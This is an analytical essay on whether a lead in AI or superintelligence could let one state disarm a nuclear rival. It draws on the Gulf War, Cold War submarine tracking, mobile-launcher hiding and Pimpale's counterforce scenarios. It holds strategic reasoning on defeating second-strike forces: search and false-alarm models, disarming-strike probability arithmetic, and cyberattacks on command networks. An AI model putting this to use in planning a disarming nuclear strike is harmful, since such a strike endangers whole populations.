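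Civilian evidence has to be used with care. Ding and Dafoe point out that an army has one main source of money, no market that penalizes slow units, and output that is very hard to measure. A company also learns every day whether its product works, while an army at peace may wait decades to find out. This suggests that armed forces at peace adopt new technology more slowly than firms. They may adopt it faster in wartime, when the pressure is far stronger. Joshi notes that Ukraine builds drones in huge numbers partly because it has dropped many of its peacetime rules and accepts standards that Western auditors would reject.

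Recent testimony about the Pentagon is consistent with Horowitz's theory. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), the OpenAI paper that includes a scenario of a century of progress in undersea sensing, draws on interviews with senior national security leaders, who often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, compared the armed forces to someone at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he said that the Defense Department was well aware of AI but needed "to get out of bed". These are opinions, and nobody has measured how much the delay reduces military capability, but they come from people who know the institutions. OpenAI also has little commercial reason to publish the view that its technology is not what matters most.

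### Skill in the 1991 Gulf War

Even a force that has bought and mastered its equipment may get less from it than the specifications suggest. Aschenbrenner credits the coalition's victory in the Gulf War to its technological lead. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the defence analyst Stephen Biddle reached a different conclusion about the same war. He wanted to explain why the coalition lost so few soldiers. It lost fewer than one in 3,000, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in its 1967 victory.

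Biddle found that about 2,000 Iraqi tanks had survived the bombing. At least 600 of them were in units that fought back, more than the German army had in Normandy in July 1944. This counts against the common explanation that air power had destroyed the Iraqi army, or its will to fight, before the ground attack. The US Marines lost fewer tanks than the army did, although they mostly used a 1960s model without the newest guns, armour or thermal sights. This counts against another explanation, the quality of American tanks.

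Biddle proposed that technology and skill had multiplied each other's effects. Iraqi units prepared their positions badly, left themselves too little warning of attack and shot poorly, and modern weapons made each mistake far more damaging. At the battle of 73 Easting, an American cavalry troop with nine tanks and twelve lighter armoured vehicles destroyed 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other vehicles in about 40 minutes. Biddle changed one factor at a time in a computer reconstruction of this battle. When he gave the Americans less advanced weapons and kept Iraqi skill the same, American losses rose about tenfold. He also concluded that without the Iraqi mistakes, coalition losses would probably have reached or exceeded the high pre-war forecasts, despite the advanced weapons.

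The political scientist Daryl Press objected that either superior technology or superior skill would have been enough to produce the result. He cited the battles of Burqan and Wadi Al Batin. At Burqan, Marines with older equipment beat off an Iraqi attack without loss. At Wadi Al Batin, he argued, Iraqi shells could not penetrate American tanks even at close range. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, answered that the Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, which is easier than attacking prepared positions. At Wadi Al Batin, at least 76 Iraqi tanks shot poorly, scoring only four to eleven hits at point-blank range, but they still knocked out four American tanks.

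Biddle's replies are convincing about the loss rate. But Press was asking why the coalition won so decisively, which may be more relevant to the dominance claim. A state that suffered ten times the losses in defeating its rival would still have defeated it. Biddle's finding matters most where the claim requires victory to be likely and to involve few losses, as it does when the loser has nuclear weapons. The finding also weakens the comparison with 1991, because the technological lead that Aschenbrenner describes had its extraordinary effect against an Iraqi army that made many mistakes, and China's army might not make as many.

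Biddle later wrote a book with a wider theory of "force employment", the way an army uses what it has. Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, a review of that book, summarizes his Gulf War article as saying that the skill gap, not technology, was the main cause. This omits the other half of his argument, that technology also mattered, since unskilled armies had lost many earlier wars without a result like that of 1991.

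The war in Ukraine provides a good reply to Biddle, because software there has begun to supply some of the skill. Joshi reports that elite drone pilots hit their targets up to 70 or 75 percent of the time, and average pilots perhaps 15 to 20 percent. When AI steers the last few hundred metres, the rate rises above 80 percent after about 30 minutes of training. His figures come from conversations with operators and manufacturers, not from a controlled trial, and steering a drone into a vehicle is a small part of what Biddle means by skill. But they show that technology can replace training as well as require it. A proponent can reasonably expect AGI to take this further, for example by coordinating artillery, armour and aircraft.

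### Prediction and judgment

How much a better AI would strengthen a military depends on which tasks it could take over. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a satellite image is a missile launcher. Judgment means deciding what outcomes are worth, such as whether to destroy the launcher if it stands beside a hospital. They argue that human judgment becomes more valuable as machines make prediction easier, because each new prediction calls for a decision about what to do with it.

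They expect the results to vary with the task:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Machines can take over, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon picks the wrong target |
| Goals that are hard to specify | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People keep the advantage, as in strategy and command |

Combat mostly falls in the lower right of this table, because the enemy hides information, and aims change as events unfold. Armed forces that rely on AI would therefore need more coordination between units and better-educated junior staff, who can tell when a prediction rests on bad data and can reprogram a system in the field. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2022) likewise concludes that AI will make people more important in war.

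This argument works well for the AI Goldfarb and Lindsay had in mind. They attribute recent advances to machine learning, not to progress towards automating the human mind. AGI as defined here would be able to do intelligence analysis and planning as well as people can, and it might work out what a commander would want in a situation nobody had foreseen. Goldfarb and Lindsay say that when people can specify their judgment in advance, decisions can move to the top of an organization and machines can carry them out. AGI might make this possible for far more tasks. Somebody would still have to choose the aims, but a handful of people could do that, and the need for thousands of skilled junior officers might shrink.

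### Whether AI could remove the delay

Proponents can also argue that AI would do much of the work that now causes delay. Staff officers write plans, engineers adapt designs, and officials fill in procurement forms, all of which AGI could do quickly. Even the sceptics accept part of this. Horowitz and Kahn list acquisition paperwork among the tasks where AI could help, and Goldfarb and Lindsay think AI can probably improve anything bureaucracies already do well.

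The gain depends on how much of the delay is work of this kind. If a programme takes T years, and AI makes a share s of it k times faster, the new time is:

T × [(1 − s) + s/k]

Suppose design, planning and paperwork take up 40 percent of a hypothetical ten-year military programme. If AI does that work ten times faster, the programme takes 6.4 years. Even if AI does it instantly, the programme still takes six. To finish within a year, AI would have to speed up more than 90 percent of the process, including construction, trials and approval. Some stages overlap in practice, but the example shows why much faster research might not let an army field new equipment much faster.

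Software has the best chance of avoiding the bottleneck. Horowitz compares a drone's airframe to a truck and its software to a brain, and says the software sometimes matters much more. A state with many suitable drones could improve them all with a software update. Cyberattacks need even less new hardware. Danzig believes whoever first uses AI to repair its own software, or to plant hidden access in an opponent's, gains an advantage that is "significant but perishable". Horowitz is more doubtful about attacks that work on demand. He says Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear centrifuges, was probably the most successful cyberattack with physical effects and was very hard to achieve. AGI might make such operations much easier, so this seems to be where a lead in AI could become usable power most quickly.

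Physical production is harder to speed up. Proponents expect robots to build factories and factories to build weapons. History gives them some support, since electrified mass production greatly raised military output. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914 and was building 30,000 a year by the end of the war. But that took four years of total mobilization in a country that already had the industry. The first robot factories would also have to be built using existing plants and existing supplies of power, machine tools and chips. Growth might be very fast after that, but the rival would be able to see much of the construction before it began.

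A state can test a sensor against its own submarines, but it cannot rehearse an attack on all of a rival's forces at once. It would have to rely on simulation, and combat forecasts before the 1991 Gulf War were poor. Biddle reports that the best published estimate of coalition casualties was too high by a factor of three and that most were too high by more than a factor of ten. A superintelligence might build much better models, but it would still lack data that the rival had kept secret. The Gulf War forecasts were too pessimistic, so an untested force may also perform better than its owner expects, but a president would have to decide whether to attack before finding out.

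Leaders would also have to give the system authority to act, or act on its advice before they could check it. War has often overcome this kind of organizational resistance, as it did in the US Navy's dispute over radio. But a state that wanted to disarm its rival by surprise would have to secure the budgets, set up the new chain of command and learn to trust the system while still at peace.

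## How adversaries adapt, and why disarming a nuclear rival takes near-certainty

The third step of the chain is that a state that has turned its lead in AI into a working military force would defeat its rival's forces, including its nuclear weapons. The rival would meanwhile be trying to prevent that. In 1957 the Gaither Committee, which advised President Eisenhower on defence, warned that a "temporary technical advance" such as a near-perfect missile defence could let either superpower come close to annihilating the other. The committee also expected no end to "technical moves and counter-moves" (Sankaran, 2025). Proponents of the dominance claim think AI will bring such an advance, while critics think the counter-moves will keep it brief or stop it from working at all.

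A countermeasure is anything an opponent does to make a new capability less effective, from using decoys to changing tactics. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Lalwani and Winter-Levy discussed three ways to defeat a rival's second strike: destroying the weapons, disabling the command networks and building missile defences. They listed countermeasures to each, many of them cheap enough for a state with much worse AI.

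### Hiding submarines and mobile launchers

Winter-Levy thinks AI would most plausibly find submarines by combining many weak signals. Sonar would pick up faint sounds, magnetic detectors would register the steel hull, satellite radar might show traces of a wake, and underwater drones would patrol large areas. An algorithm might find a pattern in this data that human analysts would miss.

Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, gives a detailed reply. He expects American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years, partly because searching for a moving object involves chance. If a submarine stayed still, one complete sweep of the area would find it. If it moves, it may slip into water that the searcher has already covered. In the simplest model, the probability of having found it after time t is:

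P(t) = 1 − e^(−t/T)

If one complete sweep takes time T, the searcher needs about 3T to have a 95 percent chance of finding the submarine and about 4.6T to have a 99 percent chance, and the chance never reaches 100 percent. These figures apply when the submarine moves at random and does not try to evade.

The model also assumes that the sensor raises no false alarms. A real detection algorithm decides thousands or millions of times an hour whether a submarine is present, and there almost never is one. At a million decisions an hour, an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce about 100 false alarms every hour. Operators can make the algorithm less sensitive, but then it misses more real submarines. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that too many false alarms can make a tracking system fail even with unlimited computing power. So the available sensors would limit how well even a superintelligence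 could track submarines, and to do better it would have to design better sensors and get them into the right waters.

Those waters are often dangerous for the searcher. Russia and China keep their missile submarines fairly close to home, in protected areas called bastions, where aircraft, ships and seabed sensors can threaten an American submarine hunting them. If the defender's sensors detect the hunter at an average rate a, and the hunter detects its target at an average rate b, the defender makes the first detection with probability a/(a + b). A defender with enough sensors to make a three times b would detect the hunter first 75 percent of the time. A missile submarine can also lead a hunter across its own side's sensors, which CIA analysts called "delousing". Winter-Levy adds simpler tricks, such as jamming signals or playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

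Stefanick's argument relies partly on his expectation that sensors and data processing will improve in parallel on both sides, so that Russia and China can install new equipment near their own coasts before the United States can use similar equipment far from home. Proponents would reject this assumption because progress would not be parallel if the United States had superintelligence and Russia and China did not. His points about noise, false alarms and distance would still apply, though better sensors might make them less important.

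Other studies disagree about how exposed submarines and mobile missiles are. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez looked at quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. He found that only AI-enhanced processing of passive sonar offered a real but incremental improvement in detection in the near term. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) argues that sensors everywhere, combined with big data analysis, could make even these weapons vulnerable. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) think new technologies could help track these weapons but could also help their owners deceive an attacker, detect an attack and keep communications working.

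Mobile missile launchers are probably easier to find than submarines. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI could search them for launchers. It would not have to find each launcher exactly. In most unclassified models, the attacker bombards the whole area where the launcher might be with nuclear warheads. If the launcher drives at speed v, and the last sighting is t hours old when the warheads arrive, that area is at most:

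A = π(vt)²

If a mobile missile launcher can drive at 40 kilometres an hour, an attacker striking one hour after sighting it would have to bombard about 5,000 square kilometres to be sure of hitting it. If AI cuts the delay between sighting and strike to half an hour, the area falls to about 1,260 square kilometres. It may be hard to cut the delay much further, because a land-based missile takes up to 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, though an attacker could do better by firing from closer or redirecting warheads in flight. The defender could make the area four times larger without AI by using launchers that drive twice as fast.

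Lalwani cites other countermeasures from Thomas MacDonald, a former Carnegie researcher. Defenders can hang netting over roads and build decoy vehicles that the attacker has to track and perhaps strike. In a crisis, they could attack satellites and move the launchers during gaps in coverage. The attacker can then respond to these measures. *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's doctoral thesis, treats this as a competition that has been going on since the start of the nuclear age.

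Chance also helps the defender. Suppose a crew draws lots to choose which of 20 tunnels to hide its launcher in. The attacker cannot deduce the choice, however intelligent it is, so it has to observe the launcher or strike all 20 tunnels. This illustrates Weisiger's point that opponents in war learn to be unpredictable.

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI could help states plan deception well enough to offset better surveillance. According to Winter-Levy, Geist also thinks some of the attacker's problems may be impossible to compute even for an extremely advanced AI. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. A superintelligence might see through false signals designed by a weaker AI, but the defender has the advantage of knowing where its own launchers are.

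During the 1991 Gulf War, the United States flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles without confirming the destruction of a single launcher. Long and Green, in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, think this failure is weak evidence about a nuclear strike. American forces had not mapped the Scuds' hiding places, and Iraqi crews used couriers and landlines, leaving few radio signals to intercept. An attacker using nuclear warheads would also need less precise locations than a pilot with conventional bombs. Since 1991, the United States has acquired stealth drones, small ground sensors and systems that combine intercepted signals in real time. Long and Green also point out that a Soviet SS-25 launcher weighed more than 100 tons and could use only certain roads, so the area to bombard might be much smaller than the formula suggests.

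### Command networks and missile defence

An attacker that couldn't find every weapon might try to stop the order to fire. The American nuclear command network includes more than 150 systems, among them warning satellites, radars and command posts. AI might help locate mobile command posts or aircraft, but it would help less against bunkers 700 metres underground, which could survive a direct nuclear hit. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to make a difference, perhaps by delaying retaliation long enough for the attacker to find the remaining weapons.

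Defenders can run several networks on different frequencies and software, patch weaknesses using their own AI, and keep some equipment off digital networks altogether. Weisiger says AGI would have no reliable way past an air gap, a physical separation between a system and other networks. But air gaps can be breached, as when Stuxnet reached Iranian centrifuges on an isolated network.

Even a successful attack on command networks might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may instruct the commander to fire if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to launch a retaliatory strike if the national leadership appeared to be gone. Neither measure requires AI as good as the attacker's. But such measures can make accidental war more likely, especially if a government gives junior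 officers authority to launch or drives its mobile launchers faster.

Missile defence would have to stop whatever the rival managed to fire, which means detecting the launch, tracking missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound and hitting them within about half an hour. Lalwani thinks American defences would probably stop a single intercontinental missile but would do much worse against a large attack. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system, costing about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, that might stop North Korea's missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

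AI could help predict a missile's path, distinguish warheads from decoys and design lighter interceptors. But it would need reliable data on those decoys, which rivals could conceal or distort, for example by manipulating their missile tests. Extra decoys are also often much cheaper than extra interceptors. Winter-Levy cites work on this competition by Laura Grego, who co-chaired the American Physical Society study *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). In his account, missile defences take years to build, and rivals would respond meanwhile. They could use more manoeuvrable missiles, fire from unexpected directions, send large salvos or attack the defences directly. They could also bypass missile defences with a nuclear torpedo such as Russia's Poseidon or a bomb smuggled into a port.

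But decoys may not work as well as people assume. *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, from CSIS, a research organization in Washington, questions how effective such countermeasures are and how easily states can develop them. Russia and China already have them on their missiles, so for those two countries effectiveness matters more than ease of development. If robot factories also made interceptors cheaper than decoys, as Aschenbrenner's forecast seems to require, the side using decoys could lose its cost advantage, though it could still smuggle in a bomb or use a torpedo.

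### How quickly opponents have adapted

Opponents usually adapt to a new weapon, but they may not do so in time. As drones became more important in the war in Ukraine, both sides invested in jammers and hung netting to catch them. Engineers then found ways around the jamming. The AI steering described earlier lets a drone finish its attack without a radio link to its pilot, and other drones trail a thin optical fibre that a radio jammer can't affect.

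CSIS's *The Enduring Role of Fires on the Modern Battlefield*, which draws on this war and others, says that predictions that new technology will make older weapons obsolete are almost always premature. For example, some observers declared the tank obsolete after early successes with antitank weapons in Ukraine. Weisiger adds that a weapon that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's obvious target, so an army has to keep replacing its best systems. He doesn't say how long an innovation usually keeps its edge, and a single figure would be hard to give because a jammer might defeat one kind of drone but not another.

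The war in Ukraine is also a limited guide to a disarming strike. Both armies can see a new weapon in use and then respond, whereas a state facing a disarming strike would have to develop its countermeasure before the weapon was first used against it. Winter-Levy cites Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields with smuggled drones as evidence that a state could deliver weapons past a perfect missile defence, but the attack also shows that surprise can succeed against strategic forces. Russia could learn from the attack because most of its forces survived.

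The Cold War contest over submarines is a better comparison, because both sides had to adapt without fighting each other. Long and Green argue that experts repeatedly overestimated how well Soviet weapons could hide. In the early 1950s, many analysts at RAND thought the United States could not find enough Soviet air bases to plan a disarming strike. But American intelligence was already learning a great deal about the bases by questioning people returning from the Soviet Union, eventually more than 300,000. In 1960, American satellites began photographing the whole country. Many experts then concluded that submarines and mobile missiles were safe because they moved.

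Early Soviet submarines carried short-range missiles, so those based in the western Soviet Union had to enter the Atlantic to threaten the United States. They passed through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the United States could concentrate its search. The US Navy had placed microphones on the seabed to make use of a layer of the ocean that carries sound for hundreds of miles. American submarines and aircraft used these microphones to learn roughly where to look. Some American submarines then followed a Soviet submarine for its entire patrol, and the late 1960s and early 1970s became known as the "happy time" of the American submarine force. At least three times in 1970 alone, an American submarine collided with the Soviet submarine it was following.

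This was a window of vulnerability, a period in which one side's new capability works because the other has not yet countered it. During the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced Delta-class submarines, whose longer-range missiles could reach the United States from near Soviet ports. They no longer had to pass through the gap, and Soviet forces could protect them in shallow waters where sound did not travel as far. The submarines were still fairly noisy, but they were much harder to track, largely because of where they could now operate. This supports the critics' point that a defender need not match the attacker's best technology. Cote (2019) similarly writes that undersea geography is destiny "to some degree".

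The United States then adapted too. It built ships that towed long, sensitive sonar arrays, and it reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later recalled that the navy could identify and locate individual Soviet submarines. He felt able to do "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarines at short notice.

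It is unclear how large the window ever was. Much of the evidence remains classified, and Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked. Winter-Levy, who accepts that the Soviet Union was sometimes slow to adapt, says the United States never came close to a splendid first strike. Even the official goal was to destroy only 50 to 75 percent of Soviet mobile missiles. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain the advantage in quietness it had over Soviet submarines. The American attack submarine fleet has also shrunk, from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022.

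The case still supports part of the dominance claim, since a state cannot counter a threat it doesn't know about. Soviet spies inside the US Navy seem to have helped Moscow understand the danger to its submarines. Winter-Levy accepts that a rival might not notice if AI suddenly made the United States much better at interpreting intelligence it already collected, though the rival would notice millions of new ocean sensors much more easily.

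### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Improved tracking does not by itself make a disarming strike possible, because the attacker has to succeed against every weapon. Suppose the rival has n weapons, and the attacker destroys each with probability p. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that none survives is:

P(none survives) = pⁿ

For an arsenal of 300 weapons:

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
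|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 30 | Practically zero |
| 99 percent | 3 | About 5 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 0.3 | About 74 percent |
| 99.99 percent | 0.03 | About 97 percent |

To have a 95 percent chance of destroying all 300 of a rival's weapons, an attacker would need about a 99.98 percent chance of destroying each one. The rival could also make the task harder by building more weapons. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), a Foreign Policy Research Institute study, calls a nuclear build-up one way to offset better tracking, though it warns of an arms race. If the rival had 600 weapons instead of 300, an attacker with a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each one would have only a 55 percent chance of destroying them all. Smaller arsenals are much more exposed. An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each weapon would have an 82 percent chance of eliminating an arsenal of 20.

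These figures depend heavily on the assumption that each strike succeeds or fails independently of the others, which is doubtful. All the missiles on a submarine sink with it, so the attacker has fewer separate targets than the number of warheads suggests. But Winter-Levy says one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single submarine could be disastrous. The attacker would also use many of the same sensors, algorithms and communications links against different targets, so a decoy that fooled an algorithm once might fool it everywhere.

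Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the attacker's method works perfectly and a 10 percent chance that it has a hidden flaw that gives each weapon a 10 percent chance of surviving. The average chance of destroying a weapon is still 99 percent, and an average of three still survive. But the chance of destroying the whole arsenal is now about 90 percent, compared with 5 percent when each weapon's survival was treated as independent. If the flaw is present, about 30 weapons survive. Assuming independence can therefore make a disarming strike look much less likely to succeed than it is. However, the attacker can't raise the chance of success above 90 percent without finding and removing the flaw, no matter how accurate the method is otherwise.

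A single breakthrough that worked against all of a rival's nuclear forces could produce odds like these. Long and Green cite a report that American intelligence once found a way to stop the Soviet high command from sending orders to its missiles, submarines and air forces. The Soviet Union later fixed the weakness, but until then one discovery might have affected all three forces. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large AI lead could change the assumption that retaliation is nearly certain. A fast takeoff would leave the rival less time to find and repair such a weakness.

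The attacker could also combine its methods. Suppose a strike destroys each of 300 single-warhead missiles with 99 percent probability, and missile defences independently stop 90 percent of those that survive and launch. Each missile then has only a 0.1 percent chance of getting through, and the chance that none does is about 74 percent. Raising the strike's own success rate to 99.9 percent per missile would have the same effect. Critics who show that each method is inadequate alone have therefore not shown that the combination would fail. But a combined attack also gives the rival more systems to deceive or disrupt, and in this example there is still a 26 percent chance that at least one weapon gets through, a risk that leaders would have to make a political decision about accepting.

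The leader would also have to know that the estimates were right. To be 95 percent confident that a method fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. A state could run some of these trials in peacetime by tracking submarines for years and checking its predictions against the submarines' returns to port. But a rival may save its best decoys and emergency procedures for a real war.

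## The reply that superintelligence would out-adapt its opponents

Proponents of the dominance claim reply to their critics that a superintelligence would be better than any human staff at noticing threats and devising answers to them, such as decoys, jammers and new patrol routes. It would foresee a rival's countermeasures and have answers ready before the rival had built anything. On this view, the long history of moves and counter-moves is a poor guide to the future, because the people on both sides had roughly equal ability.

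The reply rests on the idea that brain power is arguably the chief limit on how fast civilization develops. Bostrom made this claim in 2009, writing that all inventions have "gone through the birth canal of the human intellect". If he is right, a state that removed this limit would speed up at every stage of a military competition while its rival did not. His 2014 book also treats strategy as a skill in which an AI might far surpass people. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, describes this skill as useful for "achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition".

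Some military writers take the possibility seriously too. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* calls it "certainly possible" that superintelligence will produce a weapon able to "overwhelm, outwit, and outperform any enemy system".

The reply is most convincing where the rival's response depends on having an idea, and less so where the response depends on digging tunnels or training crews, or where the rival took its precautions years ago.

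### Faster answers at lower cost

Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* gives the most detailed account of how out-adapting an opponent might work. Its scenario is set in the mid-2030s, with either the United States or China well ahead in AI. The leading AI need not be superintelligent. It does nearly all low-expertise office work and most programming. Engineers use it to design satellites that look for submarines and mobile launchers, and interceptors for whatever survives a first strike.

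The rival works on countermeasures in the meantime, and Pimpale concedes that preserving the ability to retaliate tends to be much easier than defending against retaliation. But he expects the leader to prepare counter-countermeasures and to finish each round of design much faster than the rival. He estimates that the leader would need two to five years once its lead in AI was large enough.

In his June 2026 article, Pimpale adds an argument about cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the side building missiles can easily outspend the side building interceptors. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million, the advantage shifts to the side building interceptors. A rival might know exactly which countermeasure it needed and still be unable to afford enough of it. Earlier arms races ended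 in treaties once both sides found them too expensive, but Pimpale thinks each further year of this one would favour the side with the better AI.

In his example, the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, but he predicts only that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold. A tenfold cut would make the interceptor cost the same as the missile, before the rival added any decoys.

Even a tenfold cost cut looks hard to reach on his figures, which come from the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend about 50 to 70 percent of their money on research, engineering and administration. If AI did all of that work for free, their costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold cut, AI would also have to remove between two-thirds and four-fifths of what they spend on building and launching rockets.

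Pimpale answers that the price of parts is also largely the cost of engineering. A star tracker, which measures the direction a satellite is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. This answer is good for parts that firms make in small numbers but weaker for interceptors, because a factory that makes them by the thousand already spreads the cost of design over many units. Pimpale accepts in the longer essay that building hundreds of thousands of interceptors on schedule depends on tacit manufacturing knowledge that may be hard to automate.

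The argument also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. That may be roughly true of Russia, which in Pimpale's scenario has to rely on freely available models several years behind the best. It is much less likely to be true of China, which has its own AI industry and the larger manufacturing base.

### Comparing the speeds

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Winter-Levy said that the critical question is how two speeds compare: how fast AI progress turns into a usable advantage, and how fast the threatened states adapt. This can be put as simple arithmetic. Suppose the leader needs F months to field a new capability and be ready to use it. The rival notices after N months and then needs C months to field a counter. The window of vulnerability lasts:

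W = N + C − F

If W is zero or negative, the counter is in place by the time the capability is ready, so no window opens. The table below shows two cases, with invented figures in months.

| | Visible build-up of interceptors | Silent gain in analysing intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is ready to use the capability (F) | 48 | 6 |
| Rival notices (N) | 6 | 18 |
| Rival then needs to field a counter (C) | 30 | 6 |
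| Counter is in place (N + C) | 36 | 24 |
| Window | None | 18 months |

In the first case, the rival sees the factories and rocket launches after six months, and its extra warheads and decoys are ready a year before the interceptors. The interceptors would be ready first only if AI cut their building time from 48 months to less than 36. If AI cut it to 18 months, they would be ready a year and a half before the rival's extra warheads and decoys. Pimpale allows three to five years for building a missile defence, even with AI doing much of the engineering, and he admits that a project of this size would be very hard to hide.

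In the second case, the leader has written software that finds submarines in recordings it already collects. This involves no visible change, so the rival learns of it only when a spy reports it or when the leader's ships start turning up in suspicious places. The countermeasure might be as simple as new patrol routes, but the rival does not know it needs one. The reply is most plausible in this case, though the leader also depends most on luck here, because the rival could unknowingly end the advantage by changing its patrol routes for an unrelated reason.

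A silent advantage has another drawback for a state that wants to dominate others without fighting. Pimpale distinguishes a covert approach, in which the leader keeps the capability secret until a sudden strike, from a public one, in which the leader shows the rival that resistance is hopeless and hopes for surrender. The leader can't do both, because it would have to reveal enough to make its threat credible, and the rival would then start work on a counter. In the second case above, the leader would have about six months to get what it wanted before the threat lost its force, unless it could also overcome the counter.

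Out-adaptation is supposed to solve this problem by winning the later rounds too. Suppose the leader takes a months to overcome each countermeasure and the rival takes b months to answer each improvement. Over many rounds, the leader's capability works for this share of the time:

b / (a + b)

If both need ten months, it works half the time. If the leader needs only two months and the rival still needs ten, it works 83 percent of the time. That is a serious problem for the rival, because it has to be safe all the time while the leader can choose when to strike.

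The leader is in a worse position than this suggests because it needs several capabilities to work at once. If three of them each work 83 percent of the time, independently, all three work together only 58 percent of the time. The leader also has to know that they are working, but a countermeasure that the rival has built and not yet used looks the same as no countermeasure.

The leader's own response time also includes testing and production, which AI would speed up much less than design. Pimpale accepts that beyond some point better AI would stop speeding up research, because engineers could not run experiments fast enough. Weisiger expects even an army directed by AGI to lose equipment quickly, and factories would also have to replace those losses.

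A rival can sometimes counter a threat it hasn't noticed. If its launchers already move at random, the countermeasure is in place before the leader begins. Pimpale argues elsewhere that an early superintelligence would develop the technologies that people already foresee within 20 to 50 years, since those are the easiest, and notes that H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. Governments can read the same forecasts and prepare, although nobody who read Wells in 1914 could have built a defence against the bomb.

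Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised the same issue in an online discussion of Bostrom's idea of a decisive advantage (Grace, 2014, *Superintelligence 7*). He thought a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with a completely unprepared world, but he said he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible. In his view, the question was whether capabilities would jump rapidly and unexpectedly.

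*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a LessWrong post, argues that nuclear weapons mainly buy time, which helps only a state that can use it. China could use its own AI to strengthen its nuclear forces, and as long as this kept the United States unsure that a first strike would work, China would gain more time to strengthen them further. According to the post, even a clear American lead would therefore probably not undermine Chinese deterrence. Russia has many more warheads than China but almost no ability to compete in AI, so in the post's scenario other countries would probably outgrow it until its influence depended on nuclear weapons alone. Smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to disarm.

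This version of the reply seems better than one about "opponents" in general. Being able to disarm North Korea would greatly change world politics, but it would fall far short of dominating every rival.

Pimpale estimates that the United States leads China by about seven months, and he is very uncertain which country will be ahead in the 2030s. Seven months is much shorter than the two to five years he thinks it would take to build a disarming capability. If the lead stayed the same, then seven months into the project China would have AI as good as the AI the United States started with, and most of the building would remain to be done.

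So the lead would have to grow, and proponents give reasons to think it might. Pimpale suspects that laboratories are close in capability today because researchers take secrets with them when they change jobs, which governments could stop. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that a small initial lead could expand rapidly once one side has automated AI research. But this would be a lead in AI models, and whether a window opens depends on how quickly each country could build interceptors or move its submarines.

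### What intelligence can buy in a hiding game

Suppose a launcher crew has ten tunnels and picks one at random. The attacker can check two of them before it has to act. It finds the launcher 20 percent of the time, and greater intelligence doesn't help, since the choice is random. With n hiding places and k searches, the chance is:

P(found) = k/n

The crew cannot lower the figure either, however clever it is, because an attacker who also chooses at random will succeed 20 percent of the time against any hiding plan. Both sides can work this out on paper. Once they have, more intelligence helps neither of them within the game as described.

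A superintelligence could still do better than 20 percent, for example by inventing a better sensor. If a new kind of radar ruled out six of the ten tunnels, the attacker could check two of the remaining four and would succeed half the time. Aschenbrenner's claim about hidden nuclear weapons relies mostly on better sensors. An essay in Lawfare concedes that he could be right but adds that nuclear arsenals might turn out to be quite resistant. Pimpale hopes to find submarines with satellites, using radar that picks up the wake on the surface in some conditions and lasers that reach down about 200 metres in clear weather. Whether these would work well enough depends on the sea as well as on the designer's intelligence.

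People are bad at behaving randomly, and soldiers have routines, so a superintelligence might also notice patterns in the crew's choices. It would probably be very good at spotting them, including habits that the crew doesn't know it has. If the crew dislikes long drives and uses each of the two nearest tunnels 30 percent of the time, an attacker who has worked this out can target both and find the launcher 60 percent of the time. The crew can easily prevent this by rolling dice to choose a tunnel, provided that its officers let the dice overrule considerations such as fuel and maintenance.

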